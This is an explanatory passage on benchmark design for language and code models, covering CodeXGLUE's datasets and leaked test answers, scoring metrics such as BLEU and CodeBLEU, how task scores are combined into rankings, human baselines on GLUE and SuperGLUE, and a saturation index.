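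CodeXGLUE uses the first paragraph of a function's documentation as the search query in AdvTest, a code search task, and as the reference answer in code summarisation. The person who documents a function already knows how it works and often uses the same words as the code, whereas someone searching for it may know only what problem they want to solve.

For CodeTrans, Lu and colleagues used four open-source projects that developers had written in Java and later ported to C#: Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr. They paired functions that had the same signature (name and inputs) and belonged to classes with the same or similar names in matching folders. They then removed pairs whose shared tokens numbered less than a third of the function's length. This filter removes false matches, but also correct translations in which the C# developers had substantially rewritten the function. The remaining functions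 are therefore probably easier to translate than typical ones.

Lu and colleagues chose CodeTrans's test pairs at random, so nearly all of them come from projects that the model has seen in training. The same is true of Devign, whose functions come from two projects, QEMU and FFmpeg. LeClair and McMillan found that splitting data this way can inflate scores. POJ-104's split is stricter because none of its 24 test exercises appear in the training set. Its labels are also unusually reliable because they come from a teaching website that checks students' programs by running them.

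People labelled some of the data by hand. Devign labelled functions from security-related changes, and BigCloneBench has pairs tagged as true or false clones, although some users dispute its labels. Lu and colleagues recruited people to judge the answers only for WebQueryTest.

### WebQueryTest and its missing training set

Lu and colleagues took queries containing the word "python" from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each query, a search model derived from CodeBERT, one of the suite's baselines, picked the two most similar functions. Thirteen Python developers then judged 1,300 query-function pairs. They found that 254 of the queries were not searches for code, which left 1,046 pairs. The function answered the query in 422 of these.

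The test set at first had no matching training set, so Lu and colleagues trained their baselines on documentation from CodeSearchNet. According to *Code Search (WebQueryTest)*, the official instructions, each correct pair came with seven wrong ones with randomly chosen functions. These functions usually have nothing to do with the query, whereas even the wrong functions in the test set look relevant, because a search model selected them.

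The baselines did little or no better than programs that give every pair the same answer. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true matches it finds. A program that answers "yes" to every pair would have an F1 of 2 × 422 / (1,046 + 422), or 57.49%. The RoBERTa baseline scored the same, and CodeBERT scored 58.95%. CodeBERT's accuracy was 47.8%, compared with about 60% for a program that always answers "no".

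In July 2021 the organisers added CoSQA, 20,604 labelled pairs that Huang and colleagues had collected in almost the same way. Further training on it raised CodeBERT's accuracy to 52.87%, still below the score for always answering "no". A small improvement on this test may therefore reflect a change in how often a model predicts "yes" more than a better understanding of code.

### Three baselines and their starting code

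The suite includes three kinds of model, each suited to a different form of answer.

CodeBERT reads a whole input at once and produces a label or a list of numbers that represents it. Its developers started from RoBERTa and trained it further on 2.4 million CodeSearchNet functions. It handles clone detection, defect detection, the cloze test and code search. CodeGPT, which has the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, writes code one token at a time and handles code completion and text-to-code generation. Lu and colleagues trained one version from scratch on Python and Java functions and another, CodeGPT-adapted, starting from GPT-2. The adapted version did slightly better on both tasks.

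The encoder-decoder model turns one sequence into another. CodeBERT encodes the input, and a second network, which starts with random weights, generates the output. Lu and colleagues use it for code repair, code translation and code summarisation. For documentation translation, they replace CodeBERT with XLM-R, a model pretrained on many human languages.

CodeBERT and CodeGPT are small models, with about 125 million parameters each. Fine-tuning them took one to 30 hours per dataset on two P100 graphics processors, so a university group could repeat the work.

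The code for each task covers most of the choices that had made earlier results hard to compare. For text-to-code generation, it includes processed data, a format for predictions, a scoring program and a training command that sets the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and random seed. A team can change only the model and keep the rest, but it doesn't have to, and a leaderboard score does not show which parts it kept.

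The organisers' own scores changed between the first version of their paper and the conference version. On BigCloneBench, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 96.5 to 94.1. FA-AST-GMN, an older model designed around the structure of programs, has 95.0 in both versions, so it ranks below CodeBERT in the first and above it in the second. On POJ-104, CodeBERT's score fell from 84.29 to 82.67. A user who ran the published code later reported only 76.64, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / microsoft/CodeXGLUE issues and pull requests*. The main metric for code repair also changed, from exact match to CodeBLEU. Anyone who compares a new model with "the CodeXGLUE baseline" needs to check which version the number comes from.

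### Submissions and test answers

Microsoft accepts CodeXGLUE entries by e-mail, whereas GLUE uses a grading website. Entrants must send their test predictions, a team name and a model name. The organisers recommend, but don't require, also sending the training code and the predictions for the development set. The code could make entries easier to check than GLUE's.

CodeXGLUE has no daily submission limit like GLUE's. Microsoft only discourages "too many submissions from the same group in a short period of time", citing p-hacking, which here means submitting repeatedly until a good result appears by chance. Submissions are made by e-mail, so they also depend on someone answering, and in 2024 a user reported getting no response.

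Microsoft withholds the correct test answers for only some of the tasks, although it says that it does not release them. The answer field is blank in the line-completion examples in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "code_x_glue_cc_code_completion_line"*, and users have reported missing answers for the cloze tests, WebQueryTest and CONCODE, according to Ecosyste.ms. For Devign, however, *Defect detection* describes a test file with the same fields as the training file, including the label for whether each function is vulnerable. Anyone with that file can compute a test score as often as they like. In token-level completion, the test file contains every token the model has to predict, so the answers cannot in practice be kept secret.

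Many of the withheld answers also come from datasets that were already public. The missing lines are from PY150 and the GitHub Java Corpus, the hidden methods from CONCODE, and the cloze answers from CodeSearchNet. These answers are therefore no better protected than those to five of GLUE's nine test sets. The judgements in WebQueryTest are an exception, since the developers made them for this suite.

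### How researchers used the suite

Phan, Tran and colleagues (2021) put CodeXGLUE to a typical use within months of its release. In *CoTexT*, they trained Google's text model T5 further on code and fine-tuned it on four of the ten tasks. They copied the scores of competing models from the CodeXGLUE leaderboard, so they didn't have to train those models again.

The CoTexT paper tests three versions of its model. Version A was trained on CodeSearchNet's code alone, version B on the same code with its comments, and version C on CodeSearchNet and further code from GitHub. The table compares them with CodeXGLUE's best baseline on each task.

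| Task and metric | CodeXGLUE baseline | T5 | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, BLEU | 17.83 | 18.35 | 18.55 | 18.38 | 18.00 |
| Text-to-code generation, exact match | 20.10 | 18.65 | 20.10 | 20.10 | 19.45 |
| Repair of short functions, exact match | 16.40 | 15.30 | 21.03 | 21.58 | 20.39 |
| Repair of longer functions, exact match | 5.16 | 4.11 | 13.11 | 13.03 | 12.88 |
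| Defect detection, accuracy | 62.08 | 61.93 | 65.99 | 64.49 | 66.62 |

Phan and colleagues report the best results to date on all four tasks, but no single version of their model achieves all four. Version C is the best at detecting defects and the worst at summarisation, where it scores below plain T5. A team that enters several versions and quotes the best score for each task appears to have a better model than any it has built.

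CoTexT also has 220 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the baselines. The comparison with T5 is more informative because CoTexT has the same design and differs mainly in its extra training on code. That training helped a great deal with repair, quite a lot with defect detection, and hardly with summarisation. An average over the four tasks would have hidden these differences.

Researchers often use CodeXGLUE as a store of separate datasets with agreed splits and published scores. This suits the suite's structure, because Lu and colleagues define an overall score within each task but no formula for combining all ten. A GitHub user has since contributed an eleventh task, predicting the types of variables in TypeScript code. As of August 2024, the last recorded change to the suite's repository was from April of that year. Users were still asking about CONCODE, the cloze tests and the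 blank answers in the line-completion data in 2024, after most of the maintenance had stopped.

### Broader suites that run code

In *XCODEEVAL*, Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers tested code models on only one or two tasks, in few languages, and mostly by comparing the wording of generated code with a reference. Their suite, xCodeEval, has seven tasks built from 25 million programs submitted to the programming-contest site Codeforces. In two tasks, the model predicts which techniques a program uses or whether it compiles. In three, it writes code to solve a problem, repair a program or translate one. In the other two, it searches for programs that solve a given problem.

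CodeTrans requires a human translation of every function, so it covers only one pair of languages. Khan and colleagues run the translated code instead. They need only the original program and a set of tests, because a correct translation must give the same outputs, so a model can translate between any two of 11 languages. The suite has 62,798 tests, an average of about 50 per problem, and a program that fails any of its tests counts as wrong. The search tasks also use the test results, so a program that looks relevant but does not work is not a correct answer.

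Khan and colleagues also kept 1,354 of the 7,514 problems out of the training data, so a model cannot score well on them by remembering another person's solution from that data. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which they only prompted, solved about 28% of the programming problems when given five attempts at each. It correctly judged whether a program compiles in 63% of cases.

This consistency comes with a narrower source of programs. Every program in xCodeEval was written for a contest problem with a full description and exact rules for input and output. CodeXGLUE's functions come mostly from working software, where a function depends on other parts of a project and may have only a brief comment. xCodeEval also has no counterpart to CodeXGLUE's code summarisation, documentation translation or Bing search queries.

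## How answers are scored and combined into one number

The formulas for scoring each task and for combining the task scores can change which model comes first.

### Scores for labels and search results

Wang and colleagues use accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of items, as the only metric for GLUE tasks whose labels are about equally common, such as SST-2. But when one label is much more common than the other, a program can get high accuracy by always giving that label.

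Two other formulas address this problem in yes-or-no tasks. Let TP and TN be the numbers of positive and negative items that the model labels correctly. FP is the number of negative items it labels positive, and FN is the number of positive items it labels negative.

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

F1 ignores true negatives, so a model gets no credit for labelling negative items correctly. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gives 0. GLUE uses it for CoLA, where one label is more common than the other, and multiplies it by 100 for the leaderboard.

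Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable English. The table compares a program that calls every sentence acceptable with a model that has learned something.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls all 100 sentences acceptable | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0 |
| Gets 60 of the 70 acceptable and 15 of the 30 unacceptable sentences right | 75.0 | 82.8 | 0.38 |

F1 barely separates the two, because most of the labels here are positive. GLUE's paraphrase task MRPC has the same weakness, since about 68% of its pairs are positive and a program that always answers "same meaning" gets an F1 of about 81. For MRPC and QQP, Wang and colleagues report both accuracy and F1 and average the two scores.

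F1 is more useful when positive items are rare. Lu and colleagues say they chose it for BigCloneBench because false clone pairs far outnumber true ones. That can only be true of their filtered version, since they report over 6 million true pairs and 260,000 false ones in the full collection.

In STS-B, a model predicts a similarity score instead of a label, so GLUE uses two correlations between the predicted and human scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order.

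For the code search test AdvTest, a model ranks thousands of functions for each query, and only one is right. CodeXGLUE scores it by mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/Q) Σ 1/rankᵢ

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all queries, where rank is the position of the right function in the results. If the right functions come first, fourth and twentieth for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.43. Most of the credit therefore comes from the top few places, where a developer is likely to look. CodeBERT's MRR on AdvTest is 27.19 out of 100. A model could score about the same by putting the right function first for 27% of queries and far down the list for the rest, so the score does not mean that the right function usually came fourth.

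### BLEU and CodeBLEU

Generated code is harder to score because there are many ways to write a correct function. Exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the reference, counts every other correct version as wrong. In *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), only 63.5% of translations from Java to C# by human programming experts matched the reference exactly.

BLEU gives partial credit for shared sequences of tokens. The scoring program calculates it as follows:

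1. It splits the output and the reference into tokens.
2. For sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, it finds the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄). A repeated sequence earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares.
4. It multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. Without this, a model could score well by producing only the few tokens it was sure of.

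BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is `if (x > 0) return x;`, which has nine tokens. Both outputs below also have nine, so BP is 1.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
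| `if (x < 0) return x;` | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 59.7 |
| `if (0 < x) return x;` | 8/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 38.1 |

The first output is wrong because it reverses the condition. The second is correct but scores more than 20 BLEU points lower because its tokens are in a different order.

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to reduce such errors. It is the average of four scores:

CodeBLEU = 0.25 × BLEU + 0.25 × weighted BLEU + 0.25 × tree match + 0.25 × data-flow match

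**Weighted BLEU** compares only single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `int` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. The **tree match** parses both pieces of code into syntax trees, removes the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output. The **data-flow match** compares where each variable gets its value. It renames the variables in order of appearance, so different names don't lower the score.

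An example from Ren and colleagues shows why the last part, which compares data flow, is needed. A function returns `x` when it should return `y`. This error changes the data flow, but the function still scores 95.47 on BLEU and 100 on tree match.

In another example, the output has a wrong type conversion, a misnamed variable, a constant of the wrong type and no closing brace. Its BLEU is 75.43 and its weighted BLEU is 74.91. It shares 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of its three data-flow links (66.67), so its CodeBLEU is 69.73. A correct function that differs from the reference only in a variable name scores 88.04. CodeBLEU ranks the correct function higher, but it still gives almost 70 points to code that would not compile. The data-flow match also does not detect the reversed condition in the table above, because the variables still get their values from the same places.

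### What a model can score by copying its input

Lu and colleagues' results for code repair and translation include a "Naive" method that returns the input unchanged, which for repair is the faulty function. The table gives BLEU and exact match for functions of up to 50 tokens and of 51 to 100 tokens.

| Method | BLEU, short | Exact match, short | BLEU, longer | Exact match, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
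| Copy the input | 78.06 | 0 | 90.91 | 0 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 76.76 | 10.0 | 72.08 | 2.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 77.21 | 14.7 | 89.25 | 3.7 |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4 | 91.07 | 5.2 |

On short functions, copying the buggy code unchanged gets the best BLEU score, although it repairs nothing. Most fixes change only a few tokens, so BLEU mainly measures how much of the function a model left unchanged. A model that makes a wrong repair can score lower than one that makes no changes. Exact match ranks models more sensibly here, although it marks correct repairs as wrong if they differ from the programmer's own.

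In code translation, copying the input unchanged scores 18.54 BLEU from Java to C# and 18.69 from C# to Java. CodeBERT scores 79.92 and 72.14, and its output matches the reference exactly in 59% and 58% of cases. BLEU therefore distinguishes useful models from copying much better here than in tasks where copying scores highly.

Lu and colleagues report no CodeBLEU score for copying the faulty function unchanged, even though the conference version of their paper ranks repair models by CodeBLEU. Copying would probably score well, since BLEU makes up a quarter of CodeBLEU and a faulty function usually has nearly the same structure as its corrected version. Without that score, readers cannot tell how much of CodeBERT's 75.58 on short functions reflects repair rather than copying.

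### Whether these scores agree with human judgement

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on text-to-code generation, translation and repair. They scored each system's output on 500 test items. Ten people who knew Java and C# then rated the outputs for 50 items from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The table shows how closely each metric's scores for the systems correlated with the average ratings.

| Metric | Text-to-code generation | Translation | Repair |
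|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

CodeBLEU correlates better than BLEU on all three tasks, but this is weak evidence. Each correlation is computed from only three or four systems, most of them far apart in quality, and any metric that puts such systems in roughly the right order will correlate highly. The difference between 0.970 and 0.968 means nothing with so few systems. Ren and colleagues also split the test items into 20 blocks and found that CodeBLEU separated the systems consistently. That rules out chance as the cause of the differences, but doesn't show that a small difference reflects better code.

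The correlations also compare whole systems, so they do not show whether a function with a higher CodeBLEU score is better than one with a lower score. Ren and colleagues did not run the generated code, so their study does not show how well CodeBLEU predicts whether code works.

The data show that BLEU scores are not comparable across tasks. The best repair system had a BLEU of 92.80 but an average rating of only 2.02 out of 5, while the worst translation system had a BLEU of 44.53 and a rating of 3.25.

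The main defence of BLEU and CodeBLEU is that they are easier to use than tests that run the generated code. Ren and colleagues considered running the code and comparing its results with the reference's, but objected that this requires a separate set-up for each programming language, specific compilers and more computing power. BLEU needs only the text, and CodeBLEU also needs a parser and a list of keywords. Many CodeXGLUE items are single functions that cannot run without the rest of the project they come from. With either metric, a team can also score thousands of outputs with little computing power after every change to its model.

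Similarity to a reference is also a reasonable measure when a person will correct the output. For line completion, Lu and colleagues report edit similarity, which is based on how many single-character changes would turn the suggestion into the right line. They chose it because it reflects how much work a developer would have left. Similarity is harder to justify as a measure when someone will use the code without checking it.

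### CodeXGLUE's overall score for code search

In the first version of their paper, Lu and colleagues give CodeBERT an overall code search score of 40.28. This combines its MRR on AdvTest with its F1 and accuracy on WebQueryTest, where a model decides whether a function answers a web query:

((58.95 + 47.80) / 2 + 27.19) / 2 = 40.28

The combined score has no direct interpretation, such as the percentage of queries answered. A model can raise it by ranking functions better or by answering "yes" more often.

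CodeBERT's answers on WebQueryTest are little or no better than giving every pair the same answer. A team that kept CodeBERT's ranking on AdvTest but answered "yes" to every WebQueryTest pair would get an overall score of 38.05, only 2.2 points below CodeBERT's.

This comparison depends on label counts that contain a small error. Lu and colleagues say that developers labelled 1,300 pairs, but the counts they give (254 marked as not searches for code, 642 "no" and 422 "yes") add up to 1,318. If 642 is a slip for 624, the total and the final test set of 1,046 pairs are both right. The error hardly affects the comparison, because always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 60.3% with 642 and 59.7% with 624.

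The corrected count also shows that the RoBERTa baseline almost certainly answered "yes" every time. *CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports its accuracy as 40.34%, which is exactly 422 out of 1,046, and its F1 also equals the score for always answering "yes". Huang and colleagues later raised CodeBERT's accuracy to 63.38%, above the score for always answering "no", by adding mismatched pairs and slightly reworded queries to the training data.

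The conference version's formula omits accuracy, the metric on which CodeBERT did worse than always giving the same answer would. CodeBERT's overall score becomes (58.95 + 27.19) / 2, or 43.07, which is almost three points higher even though its MRR and F1 are unchanged.

### GLUE's macro-average and its noise

In GLUE's macro-average of nine tasks, a few large leads can outweigh many small ones. Suppose model A beats model B by 1 point on seven tasks, and B beats A by 5 points on the other two. A's leads add up to 7 points and B's to 10, so B's average is higher by 3/9, or 0.33 points, and B ranks first although A is better on seven of the nine tasks. This ranking is reasonable if a 5-point gain on one task is worth as much as 1-point gains on five others, but Wang and colleagues do not argue for that equivalence. It is especially doubtful for CoLA, because in the earlier example the better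 system gained 5 points in accuracy but 38 in Matthews correlation.

Equal weights also give a great deal of influence to individual items in small tasks. WNLI has 146 test items, so one more right answer raises the GLUE score by 100 / (146 × 9), or 0.076 points. It takes 37 more right answers on QNLI to do the same. At 65% accuracy, WNLI's standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 146) = 0.039

or about 4 points. Divided by nine, this adds a standard error of 0.44 points to the overall score from WNLI alone. RoBERTa's lead over XLNet in July 2019 was 0.1.

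That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because all models answer the same 146 items, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores. The noise in the gap between two models comes only from items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. With ten such items, the standard error of the gap is about √10 / 146, or 2.2 points on WNLI. This adds 0.24 points of standard error to the gap in GLUE score, still more than twice RoBERTa's lead.

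The overall score for CodeXGLUE's cloze test is the mean of 12 accuracies, one for each of six languages in each of two tests. The Ruby part of the `max`/`min` test has 38 items and counts as much as the Python part, which has 1,264. CodeBERT got five more Ruby items right than RoBERTa, which put it 13 points ahead on that part.

### Tasks as voters

GLUE averages scores across tasks, so the result depends on how large each lead is. HELM, a large suite from Stanford University, uses only the order of the models on each task. It ranks them by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) studies both kinds of suite by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

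An example from Zhang and Hardt shows a drawback of win rates that averages don't have. It compares models A, B and C on nine tasks, then adds model D. The order of A, B and C stays the same on every task.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before model D is added, A and B tie with ten wins each, and C has seven. Adding D puts B ahead of A, 19 wins to 16, only because B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on six. (Zhang and Hardt report 17 wins for A, which appears to be a miscount.)

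One could instead compare the models in pairs and pick the one that does better on most tasks. In this example, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. Each model loses to another, so there is no overall winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method can avoid all such problems if it uses only rankings. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models, his theorem says that no method can meet all of these conditions:

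- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method produces a consistent ranking for any combination of task rankings.

The theorem does not apply to GLUE, because an average uses the size of each lead as well as the order of the models. Adding a new model leaves the other models' averages unchanged, but averaging treats a point as worth the same on every task. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that the mean treats all the metrics as if they were of one kind, and instead proposes voting rules that users can choose to fit their own preferences.

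Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings based on averages depend on each task's weight. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the combination of these changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. Among 87 models on GLUE, 11% of pairs changed order and one model moved about 62 places, or 72% of the table's length. Among 28 models on SuperGLUE, the largest move was about nine places.

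These are worst cases, in which the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task. The results are best read as measuring how much a ranking depends on giving all tasks equal weight. Suites whose tasks produced more varied model rankings were also more sensitive to these changes. GLUE and SuperGLUE were fairly stable overall, partly because their tasks tend to rank models similarly. However, a new task adds less to a suite if it ranks models much as the existing tasks do.

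Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues argue in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) that Arrow's last condition is stricter than benchmarks need, because real rankings do not come in every possible combination. They studied HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The voters in their study are metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, rather than tasks.

They first confirmed that the problems occur in practice. They searched through combinations of models and metrics and found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. When they averaged ranks instead, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

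Even so, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the cases examined, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when the three metrics were all versions of accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

Majority comparisons are guaranteed to give a consistent ranking if the number of metrics is odd and the models can be arranged in a line where each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Model size might provide such a line, if the smallest model scores highest on efficiency and a larger one scores highest on accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues suggest testing for conditions like this before publishing a ranking. If the majority comparisons still form a cycle, they recommend reporting a model that beats all the others or, if there is none,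 a shortlist.

Most of the sets they tested were random groups of three to five models, and the conditions held less often in larger sets. Their method is therefore better suited to choosing among a few models than to ranking dozens on a leaderboard.

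## Human baselines and saturation

An overall score also makes it easy to compare models with people. The GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards each list a human score, and models passed each one within two years of that suite's release.

### How quickly the two suites filled up

GLUE appeared in early 2018 with a best baseline of 70.0, and Wang and colleagues wrote that solving it was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". In 2019, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated in *Human vs. Muppet* that people score 87.1. The table shows how models approached and passed that figure. MT-DNN is a version of BERT that Liu and colleagues trained on all the tasks together.

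| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Best baseline at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT | 80.5 (80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper) |
| 25 February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN, newer entry | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN with a new method for WNLI | 87.6 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 |

MT-DNN's jump in June came mainly from WNLI, the pronoun task with 146 test items. According to Microsoft, the new method compares the pronoun's meaning with that of each noun it might refer to, and it raised the model's WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0. WNLI counts for a ninth of the GLUE average, so this added about 2.7 points. Without that gain, the model would have scored about 84.9 and stayed below the human baseline.

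GLUE scores kept rising for a while. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* lists a score of 89.7 for Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters, and 89.9 for a version of MT-DNN with 356 million.

SuperGLUE started in 2019 with a best baseline of 71.5 and a human score of 89.8. Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be "challenging to close". In January 2021, Synced reported in *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* that a model had passed the human score for the first time. DeBERTa scored 89.9, and a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3, according to Gilbane. By 2023, people ranked 23rd on GLUE and eighth on SuperGLUE (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, 2023).

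### How people scored 87.1 on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman hired workers through Hybrid, a crowdsourcing platform. To train for each GLUE task, a worker read short instructions and answered 20 examples from the development set. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue, but this did little to select good workers because anyone could click to see the correct answer and then change their own. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the training and $17 for the main job.

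The workers then labelled 500 random test items for each task, or 145 for WNLI. Five people labelled each item, and Nangia and Bowman used the majority answer as the human answer, or the mean for STS-B's similarity scores. The GLUE organisers scored the results privately.

The figure of 87.1 therefore measures how well small groups of non-experts perform after a few minutes' training. Experts can do better. On CoLA, the acceptability task, the workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 on a different sample of 200 sentences, also by majority vote. T5 scored 70.8, above the workers and just below the students.

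The models had far more training on each task than people did. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its average score fell to 68.5, and with at most 5,000 it was 75.8. People reached 87.1 after 20 examples, although they had spent their lives using English.

Training mattered most on QQP, the task of matching Quora questions. Nangia and Bowman did not have the guidelines behind the labels and could not work out simple instructions that matched them. For example, "How do you know if you're in love?" and "How can you know if you're in love or just attracted to someone?" are labelled as having the same meaning, but "Which European countries provide mostly free university education to Indian citizen?" and "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" are labelled as different. A model can learn some of the pattern behind such decisions from 364,000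 training examples, while a person who has seen 20 has to guess.

QQP alone accounts for more than half of T5's lead over people on GLUE. T5 averaged 82.5 on the task's two metrics and people averaged 70.0, which adds about 1.4 points to T5's overall lead of 2.6. People did better than T5 on five of the nine tasks: SST-2, STS-B, MNLI, RTE and WNLI.

To see how much unclear items had lowered the human score, Nangia and Bowman also compared scores on only the items on which all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. This comparison favours people because it drops the items that divided them and keeps those that only BERT got wrong, so the true effect of unclear items is probably smaller.

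### Objections to "superhuman" scores

SuperGLUE's human scores come from more varied sources. Wang and colleagues took four of them from earlier papers and collected the rest from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned about $23.75 an hour. The workers first practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the main task. Five of them labelled each item, and the majority answer was used as the human answer.

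Declerck and colleagues argue that such scores cannot support claims that models understand language better than people do. The table uses their figures for the five systems with the best averages in 2023 and gives one metric per task.

| Task | People | Best of the five systems | Test items labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 |
| CB | 95.8 | 98.6 | 100 of 250 |
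| COPA | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 of 500 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | 166 of 166 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 98.6 | 146 of 146 |

Their first objection is that people and models answered different sets of items on most tasks. MultiRC may be one of these tasks, since Wang and colleagues note that its human score comes from a smaller release of the test set. The samples were random, so they favour neither side, but their small size makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, a score of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of about 3.1 points. This alone adds 0.4 points of standard error to the human average over eight tasks, which is four times DeBERTa's lead when it passed the human average in 2021.

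Another objection to the human baselines is that low pay may have made workers careless. Workers on ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, and the pay for MultiRC is unknown. Models outscore humans by the most on these two tasks. The long passages in both tasks could also explain the gap, and nobody has repeated the tasks with better-paid workers to separate the two causes.

The human scores also combine answers in different ways. The 80.0 for WiC, the word-sense task, is the average score of individual annotators. Most of the other scores are for the majority answer of several people, which usually cancels out some individual mistakes.

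Some benchmark labels are wrong. One BoolQ passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is labelled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. People who answer such items sensibly lose points, while a model may have learned from similar training data to give the official answer.

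Declerck and colleagues found these examples by reading through the data and do not estimate how common they are, so the effect on the human scores is unknown. They also report that some model scores fell on unanimous items, which they take as a sign that models had learned quirks of the data. That evidence is thin, because BERT's score fell only on WNLI, where it had done no better than always giving the more common answer, and on one of the two metrics for STS-B.

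Researchers tested disagreement over WiC by asking 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen about six of its items. The majority disagreed with the official label on three. For example, 18 of the 25 thought "picture" had the same sense in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but WiC labels the senses as different. The researchers had already identified at least some of the items as doubtful, so this result does not estimate WiC's overall error rate.

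### The case for a conservative baseline

Nangia and Bowman's subtitle calls their figure of 87.1 "a conservative estimate" of human performance. They wanted to know whether models could still improve on GLUE, and a low estimate is useful for this because models that score well below even briefly trained workers clearly have room to improve. Wang and colleagues likewise wrote that models had passed "non-expert" performance. The objections therefore apply more strongly to headlines about beating humans than to the original papers.

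A low human baseline is less useful once models have passed it, because it cannot show how much models could still improve. Low human baselines also affected which tasks went into SuperGLUE. Wang and colleagues rejected a task on spotting insincere Quora questions because BERT scored 67.2 and people 66.7, though they acknowledged that clearer instructions might have raised the human score.

Declerck and colleagues accept that their criticism does not show that people are better than models. The scores are good evidence that fine-tuned models predict these datasets' labels better than briefly trained workers do, but weak evidence about whether models or people have better language ability in general.

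### An index of saturation

A leaderboard can still separate models after they outscore humans, as GLUE's did in the second half of 2019. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, therefore leave human scores out of their definition of saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum the test appears to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve, the benchmark has only stagnated.

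Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Both are fractions between 0 and 1, and n is the number of test items.

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the uncertainty in the gap between the two models, and R is the size of the gap relative to that uncertainty. The index S is near 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and near 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

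On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%.

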